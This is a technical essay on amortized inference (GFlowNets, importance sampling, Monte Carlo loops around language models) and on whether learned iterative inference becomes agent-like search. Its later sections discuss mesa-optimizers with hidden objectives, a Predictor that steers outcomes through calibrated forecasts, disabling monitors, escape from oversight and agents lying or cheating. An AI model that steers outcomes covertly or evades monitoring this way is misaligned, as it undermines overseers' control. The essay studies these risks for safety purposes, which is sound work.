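| Plus Teacher | 2,453 | 51 | 247 |

Occasional random steps barely helped, because they do not carry the agent across the low-reward gap between the middle and the farther blocks, which is about 50 steps wide on the 256 × 256 grid.

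The Teacher found the most top cells on all three grids, but the benchmark is too small to show that it works on intractable targets. On the largest grid, each method could evaluate the reward 384,000 times. Picking that many cells uniformly at random would have found about 400 top cells, more than any trained network found.

Finding modes is also not the same as sampling them in the right proportions. On the 256 × 256 grid, the average error in a cell's probability fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁵ with the network's own samples to 0.94 × 10⁻⁵ with the Teacher. On the largest grid, it was practically the same for both, 1.635 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.634 × 10⁻⁶, or about 85 percent of the largest possible error. (The first of these values looks too low. A sampler that misses all but 17 top cells misses about 94 percent of the target's probability.)

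### Measuring what is missing

Two bounds on log Z show missing modes more clearly. Both average the logarithm of R(x) × ∏ P_B / ∏ P_F, the lower bound over the network's own samples and the upper bound over samples from the target. For the two-bit network that neglects strings starting with 1, the lower bound is 0.69 too low and the upper bound is 6.2 too high, so the neglected mode is much easier to detect with the upper bound.

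Kim and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on log Z for a mixture of 25 well-separated normal distributions whose true log Z is 0. Training on the network's own samples gave bounds of −1.1 and 18.3, while training with the Teacher gave −0.14 and 0.12. Computing the upper bound requires samples from the target, which are available for test problems but usually not for posteriors that are hard to sample.

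### Populations of networks

Several samplers can together cover more of the target than one if they miss different modes. *Boosted GFlowNets* trains networks one after another, each aimed at the parts that earlier networks covered poorly. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) adds a second policy that concentrates on high-reward objects the main network under-samples.

Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, trained up to 64 networks in parallel, with a classifier that divides the objects among them. The classifier assigns each network a share of every object x, and the network's reward for x is R(x) times that share. The shares of x add up to 1, so choosing a network with probability proportional to its total reward and then sampling from it recovers the original target. In the two-bit example, one network could take the strings that start with 0 and another those that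 start with 1. Each would have a total reward of 5 and supply half of the samples. In one version of the method, networks also send sampled objects to the network responsible for them.

One test of the method was a plant-breeding problem based on a genetic map of wheat. A genotype has 20 positions in ten pairs, and the goal is to have exactly one beneficial gene variant in each pair, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, optimal genotypes. With 262 million samples shared among 64 networks, the version with exchange found 39 percent of the optimal genotypes. Independent networks found 31 percent, and networks that averaged their gradients found 20 percent.

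The comparison is useful, but the problem has only 2²⁰ genotypes, about a million, and a program could check all of them with 0.4 percent of the budget. The optimal genotypes also differ in reward, because the reward includes a penalty that depends on each variant's position, so even an accurate sampler would visit some of them rarely.

### Generalizing to states the network has not visited

A GFlowNet can improve on blind exploration if its network generalizes. Suppose the two-bit network learns from strings starting with 0 that the second bit should repeat the first with probability 0.8. The same rule is correct for strings starting with 1, even if the network has never been trained on one. The network still has to extrapolate how much flow should go to a first bit of 1.

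*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) argues that a network can guess where unvisited modes are when they share structure with known ones, but that GFlowNets probably won't do much better than Markov chain methods if the modes lie at random positions.

Results on the harder hypergrids of Younis and colleagues only partly fit this view. Each grid has ten dimensions and about 10¹² cells, too many to enumerate. In one, a parity rule scatters the modes across the grid, and a network that learned the rule could predict all of them. On this grid, the version with exchange kept its coverage as the researchers split the same budget among more networks, while the number of modes found by independent networks fell by up to a factor of ten. On a grid with a few tiny, isolated modes, no method gained from more networks. These results are consistent with generalization on the structured grid, but better exploration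 could also explain them.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved how far a low loss can be trusted. Let D be the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the network's distribution and the target, one in each direction. Then

D ≤ c × √(C × loss),

where the loss is the average squared log ratio during training and c, which is at most 2, measures how much the forward and backward path probabilities disagree. C is the largest value, over all paths, of a path's share of this disagreement divided by its share of the training samples. In the faulty two-bit network, c is about 1, C is about 500,000 and the loss is 0.00019, so the bound is 9.8. The actual D is 6.9. The small loss guarantees little because training almost never samples the paths where the disagreement lies.

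Hu and colleagues also proved that training with good coverage brings the sampler closer to the target, up to an error that depends on what the network can represent. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) also gives formal guarantees on convergence and sample efficiency, though Hu and colleagues note that its training objectives differ from the commonly used squared log ratio. A guarantee that assumes coverage does not show when a network will generalize to a mode that training never reached.

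### The sum behind each step

The construction steps of a GFlowNet are explicit, and a program can log them. But choosing a step correctly requires knowing the flow through each partial object, which is the sum of the rewards of all finished objects that can follow from it. (If different routes lead to the same object, each route carries part of its reward.)

In the lawn example, suppose the grass is wet and a GFlowNet first decides whether it rained. The correct probability of rain at this step is the share of the total flow that goes through "rain", which is 0.708, the answer to the original posterior query. The network has to produce this probability in its first forward pass.

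The same happens in the clause network with 40 coins. Suppose the reward is 1 if the coins satisfy every observed clause and almost 0 otherwise. The flow through "the first coin is heads" is then essentially the number of solutions in which that coin is heads, out of 2³⁹ ways to set the other coins. A network that got these flows right for every satisfiable formula would construct a solution in 40 passes, one per coin. One pass per coin is still a polynomial amount of computation, so the earlier argument against accurate predictors of polynomial size applies.

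A GFlowNet can learn the flows during training if they follow a learnable pattern. On graphs of small treewidth, for example, the flows can be derived from the tables that variable elimination computes. When there is no such pattern, errors in the flows add to the amortization gap, which explicit code can partly correct by weighting the samples. The construction steps provide little working memory, because each one records a choice about the object, not an intermediate result. If judging a partial object takes a long chain of dependent computations, there is again pressure toward internal iteration within each pass.

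### Reasoning as the sampled object

A GFlowNet's construction steps can hold intermediate results if the object it builds is a piece of reasoning. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats the text between a question and its answer as an unknown with a posterior. A language model can compute the joint probability of a question, a given piece of reasoning and an answer, but normalizing it requires a sum over every possible piece of reasoning. The paper uses GFlowNet training to teach a language model to sample from this posterior, and does the same for missing sentences in the middle of a text and for sequences of tool use. Markov chain methods struggle here because good proposals are hard to design for text with many separate modes, and each input requires a new chain.

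Writing out the reasoning spreads a long calculation over many passes, but finding the correct probabilities for the first words still requires the hard sum, because those probabilities depend on how many good continuations follow.

Younis and colleagues describe a later method, by Bartoldson and others (2025), in which several machines sample text in parallel and add it to a shared store of training examples. This greatly speeds up the training of language models, but all the machines run earlier copies of the same policy and tend to miss the same modes.

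### The link with reinforcement learning

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, with a bonus for keeping its choices random. Tiapkin and Naumov (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that GFlowNet training with a fixed backward policy is a problem of this type. Each step earns log P_B, the finished object earns log R(x), and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1.

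In the two-bit example, log P_B is 0, so a policy's total is its average log-reward plus its entropy. A policy that always produces 00 gets ln 4, or 1.39, and has no entropy. A policy that picks 00 or 11 with equal probability gets 1.39 plus 0.69 for entropy, or 2.08. Sampling in proportion to the rewards gives an average log-reward of 1.11 and an entropy of 1.19, for a total of 2.30. This equals ln 10, or log Z, which is the maximum for any policy.

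If the entropy bonus had weight 0.5, the best policy would sample in proportion to the squared reward, and 00 would get probability 0.47 instead of 0.4. With no bonus, the best policy would produce only objects with the highest reward. The log P_B terms correct for objects that can be built in more than one way. If a policy can add three parts in any order, six paths lead to the same object, and without the correction the policy would produce that object too often.

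Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, used the equivalence to adapt the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. An early attempt to train samplers with PPO failed, which they attribute to missing entropy and log P_B terms. Their corrected version covered the target better than standard GFlowNet losses on two molecule tasks. On the larger task, trajectory balance matched it on the lower bound for log Z, but the upper bound for trajectory balance suggested that it had missed modes. The corrected version trains on recent samples from its own policy, so other methods probably miss some modes because of poor optimization and not only because they explore too little.

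The equivalence lets us use the tools of reinforcement learning for sampling, but it does not make the sums behind the flows any easier to compute. In reinforcement learning terms, log F(s) is the value of state s, meaning the total reward plus entropy that the best policy can expect from s onward. A GFlowNet still does not maximize reward in the ordinary sense. Its actions only add parts to an object, and when the target is a posterior, the reward depends only on the prior and the evidence.

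## Keeping the iteration in explicit sampling code

A GFlowNet with slightly wrong flows draws explanations in slightly wrong proportions. Ordinary code can correct this if it can compute how probable each explanation is under the true model. Importance sampling, Markov chain Monte Carlo and sequential Monte Carlo all make this correction. In each, a neural network proposes candidates, and fixed code then weights, accepts or copies them. This reduces the pressure on the network to iterate internally but doesn't remove it.

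### Weighting candidates

Importance sampling draws candidate explanations z from a proposal q(z | x), where x is the evidence. Each candidate gets the weight

w = p(z, x) / q(z | x).

The estimated posterior of a statement is the total weight of the candidates in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all candidates. The joint probability p(z, x) is usually easy to compute even when the posterior is not.

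Suppose the grass is wet, and a network proposes "sprinkler only", "rain only" and "both" with probability 1/3 each. Their joint probabilities with wet grass are 0.189, 0.369 and 0.089, and dividing each by 1/3 gives weights of 0.567, 1.107 and 0.267. The two candidates with rain have 1.374 of the total weight of 1.941, which gives the exact posterior probability of rain, 0.708, although the network proposed rain two thirds of the time.

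With enough samples, the estimate approaches the exact posterior if the proposal gives some probability to every explanation the posterior allows. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target (here, the posterior) from the proposal. A divergence of 10 nats therefore requires about 22,000 samples.

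Divergences add up over independent parts of an explanation. A proposal that is off by 0.1 nats on each of 100 independent unknowns has a total divergence of 10 nats. With 1,000 such unknowns, the divergence is 100 nats and the number of samples needed is about 3 × 10⁴³.

The threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the full theorem, which says that with exp(KL + t) samples, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus a term for weights far above the typical size. Bringing e^(−t/4) down to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as many samples as the threshold, or 220 million at 10 nats. This is an upper bound on the error, so fewer may be enough. With far fewer samples than the threshold, the estimate is usually too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the mean squared error can be infinite even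 when the divergence is finite, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, very large ones.

### Accepting and resampling candidates

Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps one current explanation z and repeatedly tries to replace it. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the network proposes a new explanation z′ with probability q(z′ | z), and the code accepts it with probability

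A = min{1, [p(z′, x) × q(z | z′)] / [p(z, x) × q(z′ | z)]}.

If the code rejects z′, the chain stays at z for another step. The rule uses only a ratio of joint probabilities, so the intractable sum over all explanations cancels. In the lawn example, if proposals in both directions are equally likely, the code always accepts a move from "sprinkler only" to "rain only" and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.189/0.369, or 0.51. The chain therefore spends about twice as much time at "rain only" as at "sprinkler only", which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

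Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, summarize the conditions for the chain to converge. The proposals must be able to reach every region with positive probability, and the chain must not return to the same state at fixed intervals. Even then, the mixing time, which is the number of steps before the chain samples the target adequately, can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

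Sequential Monte Carlo builds many candidate explanations in parallel, one piece at a time. After each piece, the code multiplies a candidate's weight by the ratio of its new joint probability to its old one, divided by the network's probability of proposing that piece. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the code resamples by copying heavy candidates, dropping light ones and resetting the weights. It usually decides when to resample using the effective sample size, 1/ΣWᵢ², where the Wᵢ are the weights scaled to sum to 1. Four candidates with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9.

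As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches the exact posterior. Resampling also lets the code correct a proposal's errors 0.1 nats at a time for the 100 unknowns above, instead of 10 nats at the end. However, the code may drop every copy of a candidate that looks poor early but would have fit the later evidence best, and no later step brings it back.

### Modes that the proposal misses

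None of the three methods can find a region that the network never proposes. The faulty GFlowNet from the two-bit example produced a 1 as the first bit only once in a million samples, although half of the target's probability is on strings that start with 1. A thousand samples from it will almost certainly all start with 0.

- In importance sampling, all of these samples have the same weight, so the effective sample size is a perfect 1,000. The estimated probability that the first bit is 1 is 0 instead of 0.5.
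- A Metropolis–Hastings chain that uses the network's samples as proposals needs about a million steps to reach a string starting with 1. It then stays among such strings for about a million steps, because it accepts a move back only once in a million tries. Over billions of steps the proportions come out right.
- In sequential Monte Carlo, none of a thousand candidates is likely to start with 1, and resampling only copies candidates that exist.

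This example requires millions of samples, although the rule of thumb gives only 500 for its divergence of 6.2 nats. The rule fails because the weights are of two very different sizes, and the error term for unusually large weights dominates the bound. If the network gave the missing strings a probability of exactly zero, no number of samples would help.

### The Explainer

The 2026 version of the Scientist AI proposal also runs a loop around a network, but divides the work differently. Bengio and colleagues define the Explainer as a trained generative model that proposes statements relevant to a query. The Predictor then evaluates them. For a context x and a statement y, the procedure runs as follows.

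1. The Explainer proposes a small set of statements that could help explain y. It can also propose a structure, such as a chain or a graph, that fixes which statement depends on which.
2. The Predictor gives the probability that the first statement is true, and the system draws "true" or "false" with that probability. It does the same for each later statement, given the values drawn so far.
3. The Predictor gives the probability of y, given x and all the drawn values.
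4. The system repeats this with new draws and new sets of statements, and returns the average.

Suppose the query is whether the sky is cloudy, given wet grass, and the Explainer proposes "the sprinkler ran" and "it rained". An exact Predictor gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.43. It then gives rain a probability of 0.32 if the sprinkler ran and 1 if it did not. Its final probability of a cloudy sky is 0.444 if both happened, 0.048 if only the sprinkler ran and 0.878 if it only rained. The average of these final answers over repeated draws approaches 0.576, the exact posterior. With 100 draws, the typical sampling error is 0.037.

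Bengio and colleagues use no importance weights or acceptance step. If the Predictor's judgments are exact, neither is needed, because the law of total probability makes the average correct for any set of statements. The Explainer chooses the questions but not the answers. A missing statement therefore does less harm than a missing mode does in the other methods, because the Predictor still accounts for the unmentioned possibilities as well as it can.

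The drawback is that nothing corrects the Predictor's errors. If it gave the sprinkler a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.43, the average would approach 0.81, and more draws would only bring it closer to that wrong value. Walecki and colleagues could correct their network's samples by weighting them because their medical model supplies an exact joint probability. The Scientist AI has no comparable formula for arbitrary statements in natural language.

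If a query involves a record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among its statements. For "the gardener said that the sprinkler ran", it must include "the sprinkler ran". During training, this forces the Predictor to assign probabilities to facts that nobody observed directly, and gradients from the observed data then adjust those probabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient, not as an independent source of truth. They specify what it must do but report no experiments with it.

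### Monte Carlo around language models

The best current evidence on outer loops comes from language models. Karan and Du sample from the power distribution, which raises a model's probability for each complete text to a power α and rescales. With α = 4, a text twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Sampling from this distribution poses the same computational problem as sampling from a posterior over facts, though it isn't one, because the relative probability of any two texts is easy to compute and the normalizing sum is not.

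Low-temperature sampling raises each token's probability to a power, which gives a different result from raising the probability of the whole text to that power. Suppose one first word leads to a single ending with probability 0.44, and another leads to two endings with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives the first word a 55 percent share, while squaring the probabilities of the first words gives it 38 percent. Choosing the first word correctly requires summing the squared probabilities of the whole texts over all endings.

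Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings instead of computing that sum. Their program generates text in blocks of 192 tokens and, after each block, makes ten attempts to improve the text so far. In each attempt it picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and applies the acceptance rule. They tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model without reinforcement learning. The model solved 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 percent at low temperature and 74.8 percent with the loop. Reinforcement learning brought the same model to 78.5 percent. Lowering the temperature alone produced most of the gain over ordinary sampling. The loop added 5.8 points and generated about 8.8 times as many tokens.

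Later work reduced the computation the loop needs. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, note that choosing positions at random wastes most attempts because the model is nearly certain of many tokens, so they concentrate on positions where it is uncertain. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the chain with a correction to each token's probabilities. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use sequential Monte Carlo with proposals at a particular low temperature. They prove that, among proposals that don't look ahead, only this temperature keeps a candidate's weight from depending on which token the model draws.

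The weights can still drift apart, because some candidates pass through more uncertain stretches of text than others. With α = 4, an average difference of 0.01 nats per token in the relevant measure of uncertainty adds up to 30 nats over 1,000 tokens, a factor of about 10¹³ in weight. Azizi and colleagues therefore resample and raise α gradually. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 were:

| Method | Problems solved | Waiting time |
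|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 1.00× |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 1.24× |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 28.30× |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8% | 2.5–3.5× |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 1.61× |

The last three rows differ by a handful of problems. The waiting times understate Power-SMC's computation, because it runs all its candidates at once and needs a forward pass per token for each. A Metropolis–Hastings chain has to finish one decision before it starts the next. Azizi and colleagues calculate that with ten attempts per block, it takes at least six times as long as ordinary generation, however good the implementation.

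These gains do not extend to every task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method of Karan and Du on harder competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On 30 problems from 2025, the loop solved 13.75 percent, and always picking the most probable token solved 13.33 percent. On 90 older problems, the figures were 10.00 and 11.11 percent. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. The likely reason is that the acceptance rule favors text with high probability under the model, and repetitive text can have high probability without being right.

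Changing how the chain explores is one remedy for missed modes. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a second chain with a lower power, which accepts changes more freely, and periodically proposes swapping the two chains' texts. This helps a chain that is stuck at one solution, but not with solutions that the model practically never generates.

Learning enters again when text must satisfy a constraint. If a sentence must contain the word "winter" and only one in 1,000 sentences from the model does, sequential Monte Carlo with 100 candidates has about a 10 percent chance of finding any valid sentence, because the weights don't favor any candidate until the word appears or the sentence ends. Karan and Du describe earlier work by Zhao and colleagues (2024), who train functions to estimate a partial text's expected future reward and use them to update the candidates. These functions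 address the problem by learning to approximate the intractable sum over continuations. The hidden Markov model that steered GPT-2 large toward its keywords also approximated this sum, using an exact calculation on a simpler model.

### What the outer loop still rewards

An outer loop works best on serial queries with obvious next steps. In the formula with 998 forced deductions in sequence, the Explainer could propose the statements in order and the Predictor could evaluate each one given those before it. Each call would need at most one deduction, so carrying out the whole chain inside the network would gain almost nothing on this query.

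This holds only if training scores the averaged answer. If training also scores direct answers to long chains, those answers still improve with internal iteration.

Better proposals are also still useful. Suppose code searches for the clique of 50 among 10,000 people by guessing members at random, with a 1 in 200 chance of being right each time, and a network checks each guess.

| Guesses by the outer code | Cliques found |
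|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

A network that tried out many members internally before proposing one could raise the success rate about tenfold if the outer loop allows 20 guesses, but could add less than one percentage point if it allows 1,000. The reward for internal search therefore shrinks as the outer loop's budget grows, but it disappears only if that budget is large enough for the hard queries.

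The same trade-off holds for importance sampling. A network that is twice as deep takes about twice as long per sample, and the required number of samples is about exp(KL), so doubling the depth reduces total time if it lowers the KL divergence by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A proposal that is 10 nats off can improve by that much, but one that is only 0.5 nats off cannot. Training can push in the same direction without any decision by the developers. If a proposal network is trained with the log score on simulated pairs of explanations and evidence, its average excess loss equals the divergence, so each nat of loss it removes cuts the samples needed by a factor of about 2.7.

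Plain averaging may put more pressure on the Explainer to search internally than guess-and-check code would. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which can justify much more confidence in a conjecture than a direct estimate can. Suppose the direct estimate is 0.5, a good sketch raises it to 0.99, and the Explainer finds a good sketch once in 100 attempts. The average over 100 attempts is about 0.505, while code that checks each sketch and keeps a valid one would return 0.99. With averaging alone, the system benefits only if the Explainer proposes good sketches most of the time, which would require it to search many possible sketches within a single generation. The surrounding code could reduce this pressure by adding verified sketches to the context of later queries.

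When a query is infeasible, neither a loop in the sampling code nor iteration inside the network helps. For other queries, a loop in the sampling code removes most of the incentive for the network to learn long chains of routine steps. The network still benefits from choosing candidates well and judging them accurately, and both tasks can require computation that resembles search.

### Readable steps and hidden steps

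When the sampling loop is written in explicit code, an engineer can list every proposal, weight and rejection, rerun the code with a different budget, and confirm that the acceptance rule is the one in the source file. The Sudoku solver HRM runs its loop internally, so Rodrigues and Kang had to infer what the loop does by changing the model's internal states. An outer loop also adds serial computation without adding opaque serial depth, as long as only readable statements pass between calls to the network.

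A readable statement is more informative in the Scientist AI than in ordinary written reasoning, because the answer is computed from the statement's truth value. Engineers can set "the sprinkler ran" to false and see how much the answer changes. They can also compare the Predictor's direct answer with the average. The two would agree if both were exact, so a large difference means that at least one is wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale that merely looks plausible would violate the consistency constraints among the stated probabilities, a violation that the training loss penalizes.

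The record covers only what passes between calls. Each judgment, and each token the Explainer writes, still comes from a forward pass with its own hidden computation. Bengio and colleagues concede that internal representations may contain beliefs that never appear as statements. They also list a hidden optimizer as a remaining concern. It could give generally coherent explanations while steering the outputs that matter for safety, so they do not rely on the explanations alone to rule it out.

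Sampling in readable code takes time. With ten statements and 100 draws, the Predictor runs 1,100 times per query. Draws can run in parallel, but the ten judgments within a draw must run in sequence if each depends on the last. A guardrail that checks every action of a fast agent may not have enough time for this. Developers could then train a network to reproduce the averaged answers in a single pass, as Dubey and colleagues did with exact posteriors. On queries where the average is accurate only because of its many steps, that training would reward the network for doing those steps internally.

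## Whether iterative inference is search of the kind that matters for agency

When a network learns to reproduce the results of an iterative algorithm that engineers wrote as readable code, the iteration can end up inside the network. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the iteration does. A system that adds up probabilities and one that looks for ways to disable a monitoring system can both take thousands of steps, but only the second resembles an agent.

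### Optimizers, selection and control

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning program fits this definition, but a bottle cap does not, because it keeps water in the bottle without running any search. Since the definition concerns a system's internal algorithm, behavior alone cannot settle whether the system meets it.

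Training is an optimizer because it searches over weights for a low loss. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. Training follows a base objective, such as the log score. The network's own search follows a mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote down and which only has to work well in training. In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and either goal earns the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would navigate skillfully to those objects instead of the doors.

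Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system with an internal search will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Abram Demski responded in *Selection vs Control* by dividing optimization into those two kinds. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, can try any candidate, measure how good it is and try another, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, and each decision affects which options remain.

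A system can both select and control, as a chess program does when it controls a game by selecting among moves that it examines on a simulated board. A thermostat controls a room without selecting anything, and a plant achieves complicated results with no search and no visible representation of a target. Demski therefore thinks systems become "agent-like" at some point before they contain a search, though he offers the distinction between selection and control as a rough clustering, not a formal definition.

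In a trained predictor, selection refers to how the network computes an answer, and control refers to whether its answers steer events. Selection inside the network is a concern mainly because it can make control more effective.

### Four computations compared

| | Candidates | What scores them | Effect on the world | What remains after the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | None, only messages that change each round | Nothing | Only through the reported probability | Nothing |
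| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Complete explanations, one at a time | Joint probability with the evidence | Only through the reported probability | Nothing |
| Proof search | Proof steps and partial proofs | A proof checker, and estimates of which steps look promising | Only through the reported result | Possibly a store of proved lemmas |
| Planning over actions | Sequences of actions | How desirable the predicted outcome is | The system carries out the chosen actions | The aim, and a changed world |

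Belief propagation revises one set of messages and never compares alternatives. Its fixed points are stationary points of the Bethe free energy, so an outside observer could describe it as optimizing that quantity. But the algorithm never computes the Bethe free energy, so it is not an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, just as the bottle cap is not.

Markov chain Monte Carlo proposes, scores and rejects candidates, but it is designed to visit explanations in proportion to their probability. In the wet-lawn example, the chain accepts about half of the proposed moves from "rain only" to "sprinkler only", although "rain only" is more probable. A search for the most probable explanation would reject them all. The two procedures differ only in the exponent that the acceptance rule applies to the probability ratio. With an exponent of 4, the chain accepts only 7 percent of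 these moves, and with much higher exponents it becomes an ordinary search for the most probable explanation.

Proof search fully meets the definition, because it looks through many candidates for one that satisfies an explicit objective. A predictor that did this internally on hard mathematical queries would be a mesa-optimizer. That alone seems to pose little danger, since the objective depends only on whether each step follows from the axioms.

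A plan, in contrast, scores well because of what would happen if someone carried it out. A predictor may still need to plan to answer some queries. To predict a strong chess player's next move, it might search through moves and score them by how well they serve the player's aim. But the result is only a probability about the player's behavior, and the aim has no role once the query is over. The main concern about such a predictor is therefore that the aim might influence its behavior outside that query.

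### From inference to goals

Much of the computation used for inference also works for planning. Suppose a gardener wants wet grass and controls the sprinkler, so that it no longer depends on the clouds. Rain has probability 0.5. With the sprinkler on, the grass is wet with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945. With it off, the probability is 0.45. The gardener uses the same tables and the same kind of sum as the posterior query, then compares the two probabilities and turns the sprinkler on because wet grass is the preferred outcome.

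A network with a general search routine might therefore need only a small change to pursue a different objective. Some alignment researchers hope to find the search routine inside a trained network and point it at a target that people choose. But having the search separate from its target would also make it easier for training to supply a bad target by accident.

Hubinger and colleagues add that a system that reasons about people has to reason about optimizers, and might reuse that machinery for its own optimization. This matters for Scientist AI because most of its data record what people wrote or said in pursuit of goals.

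They also give a simple model of when training favors a learned search. Let P be the amount of optimization that training performs, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The network can search with x bits in each situation, but building that ability uses up f(x) bits of training. The optimization available per situation is then

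(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose training supplies P = 10,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes 100 of them, so f(x) = 100x. With 10 kinds of situation, training can tune the policy for each with 1,000 bits, while a network that relies entirely on search gets 100 bits in each. With 1,000 kinds, tuning gives only 10 bits each, and search still gives 100.

The variety of queries a general predictor faces may favor search less than the model of Hubinger and colleagues suggests, because the model assumes that the policies have nothing in common, and many queries do share structure. For the disease with forty symptoms, 41 numbers are enough to answer about a trillion different queries without search. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy, and they expect penalties on running time to work against learned search. They also conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem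 is never a mesa-optimizer. A fixed number of layers strictly limits running time, and a recurrent network that stores intermediate results relaxes that limit.

Choosing what to compute also links search to agency. Demski points out that a good search has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, and that this is a control problem because time spent on a bad candidate can't be recovered. A predictor that chooses only among internal steps controls nothing except its own computation, but this changes if it can call tools. Bengio and colleagues would allow calls such as database lookups and simulations if these serve only to reduce the error on the current query, and they say that success for any learned component that picks the calls should mean a lower training objective. But a call to an outside service is an action, so a component that chooses calls for the information they return is planning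 over actions to improve accuracy.

Predictions can also influence what they predict. In an example adapted from Bengio and colleagues, a token moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast for "right" is between 0.25 and 0.75, the token moves right with exactly that probability, so publishing any forecast in this range makes it correct. Suppose a Predictor forecasts 0.75 whenever the token is to the left of position 10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. The token would get from 0 to 10 in about 20 steps and then stay nearby, and the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated throughout. Accuracy alone therefore does not prevent a Predictor from steering outcomes. This Predictor needs no search, because a single comparison determines each forecast.

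### What the training signal rewards

The token does not show that training would produce such a Predictor. All forecasts in the range are equally accurate, so the log score does not favor the ones that lead to position 10. Reinforcement learning trains on outcomes instead, adjusting a network toward behavior that earned rewards. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio (2026) attributes recent misbehavior by AI agents partly to this kind of training. He describes the resulting systems as approximately searching for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and expects larger models with longer training to search better.

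Bengio and colleagues forbid such rewards through a requirement called consequence-invariance. Training must never reward, rank or select a Predictor based on the downstream effects of deploying its answers. This also rules out choosing among saved versions of a network by their error after deployment. The Predictor may still learn to predict effects, including those of its own answers.

The formal definition of consequence invariance uses shuffles of the future, which rearrange possible worlds while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, a shuffle might swap heads and tails for a fair coin toss next year. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a query and to its shuffled version. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior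 is consequence-invariant. A real Predictor will usually violate the condition by making lopsided errors, so they impose it on training rather than on the trained network.

In the token example, exchanging left and right is a valid shuffle. If an invariant Predictor pushes the token toward 10 from some position, it must push equally hard toward −10 from the mirror-image position, so it cannot steer toward 10 from everywhere. It can still steer toward 0, because the exchange leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection's strength depends on the number of such symmetries, and that the requirement is difficult to certify from a system's behavior.

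They deal with self-fulfilling forecasts separately. The Predictor has to treat releasing an answer as an intervention, and a released forecast should equal the Predictor's own estimate given that release. When several forecasts pass this test, as they do for the token, ordinary code picks one by a documented rule, so the choice that could steer the token is made in code that people can audit.

The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it would have to reconstruct any longer plan from each new query. This barrier is weaker than it sounds, because copies of one network respond alike without communicating, and the queries the guardrail uses to estimate harm may include a history of earlier queries.

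Internal iteration is compatible with all of these requirements. How a loop lowers the loss on a fixed dataset does not depend on what deployment would cause. The loop could be dangerous only indirectly, by making accidental harm more likely.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of such accidents. They start from a specific harm, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log odds of that harm, compared with always abstaining, by more than a chosen limit. They then group all possible Predictors into narrow bands of equal training loss and define two quantities:

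- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, measured over randomly initialized networks.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad times its initial value, which is at most R_shell. The average over bands therefore cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most 10⁻⁹. The argument rests mainly on the claim that both quantities are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

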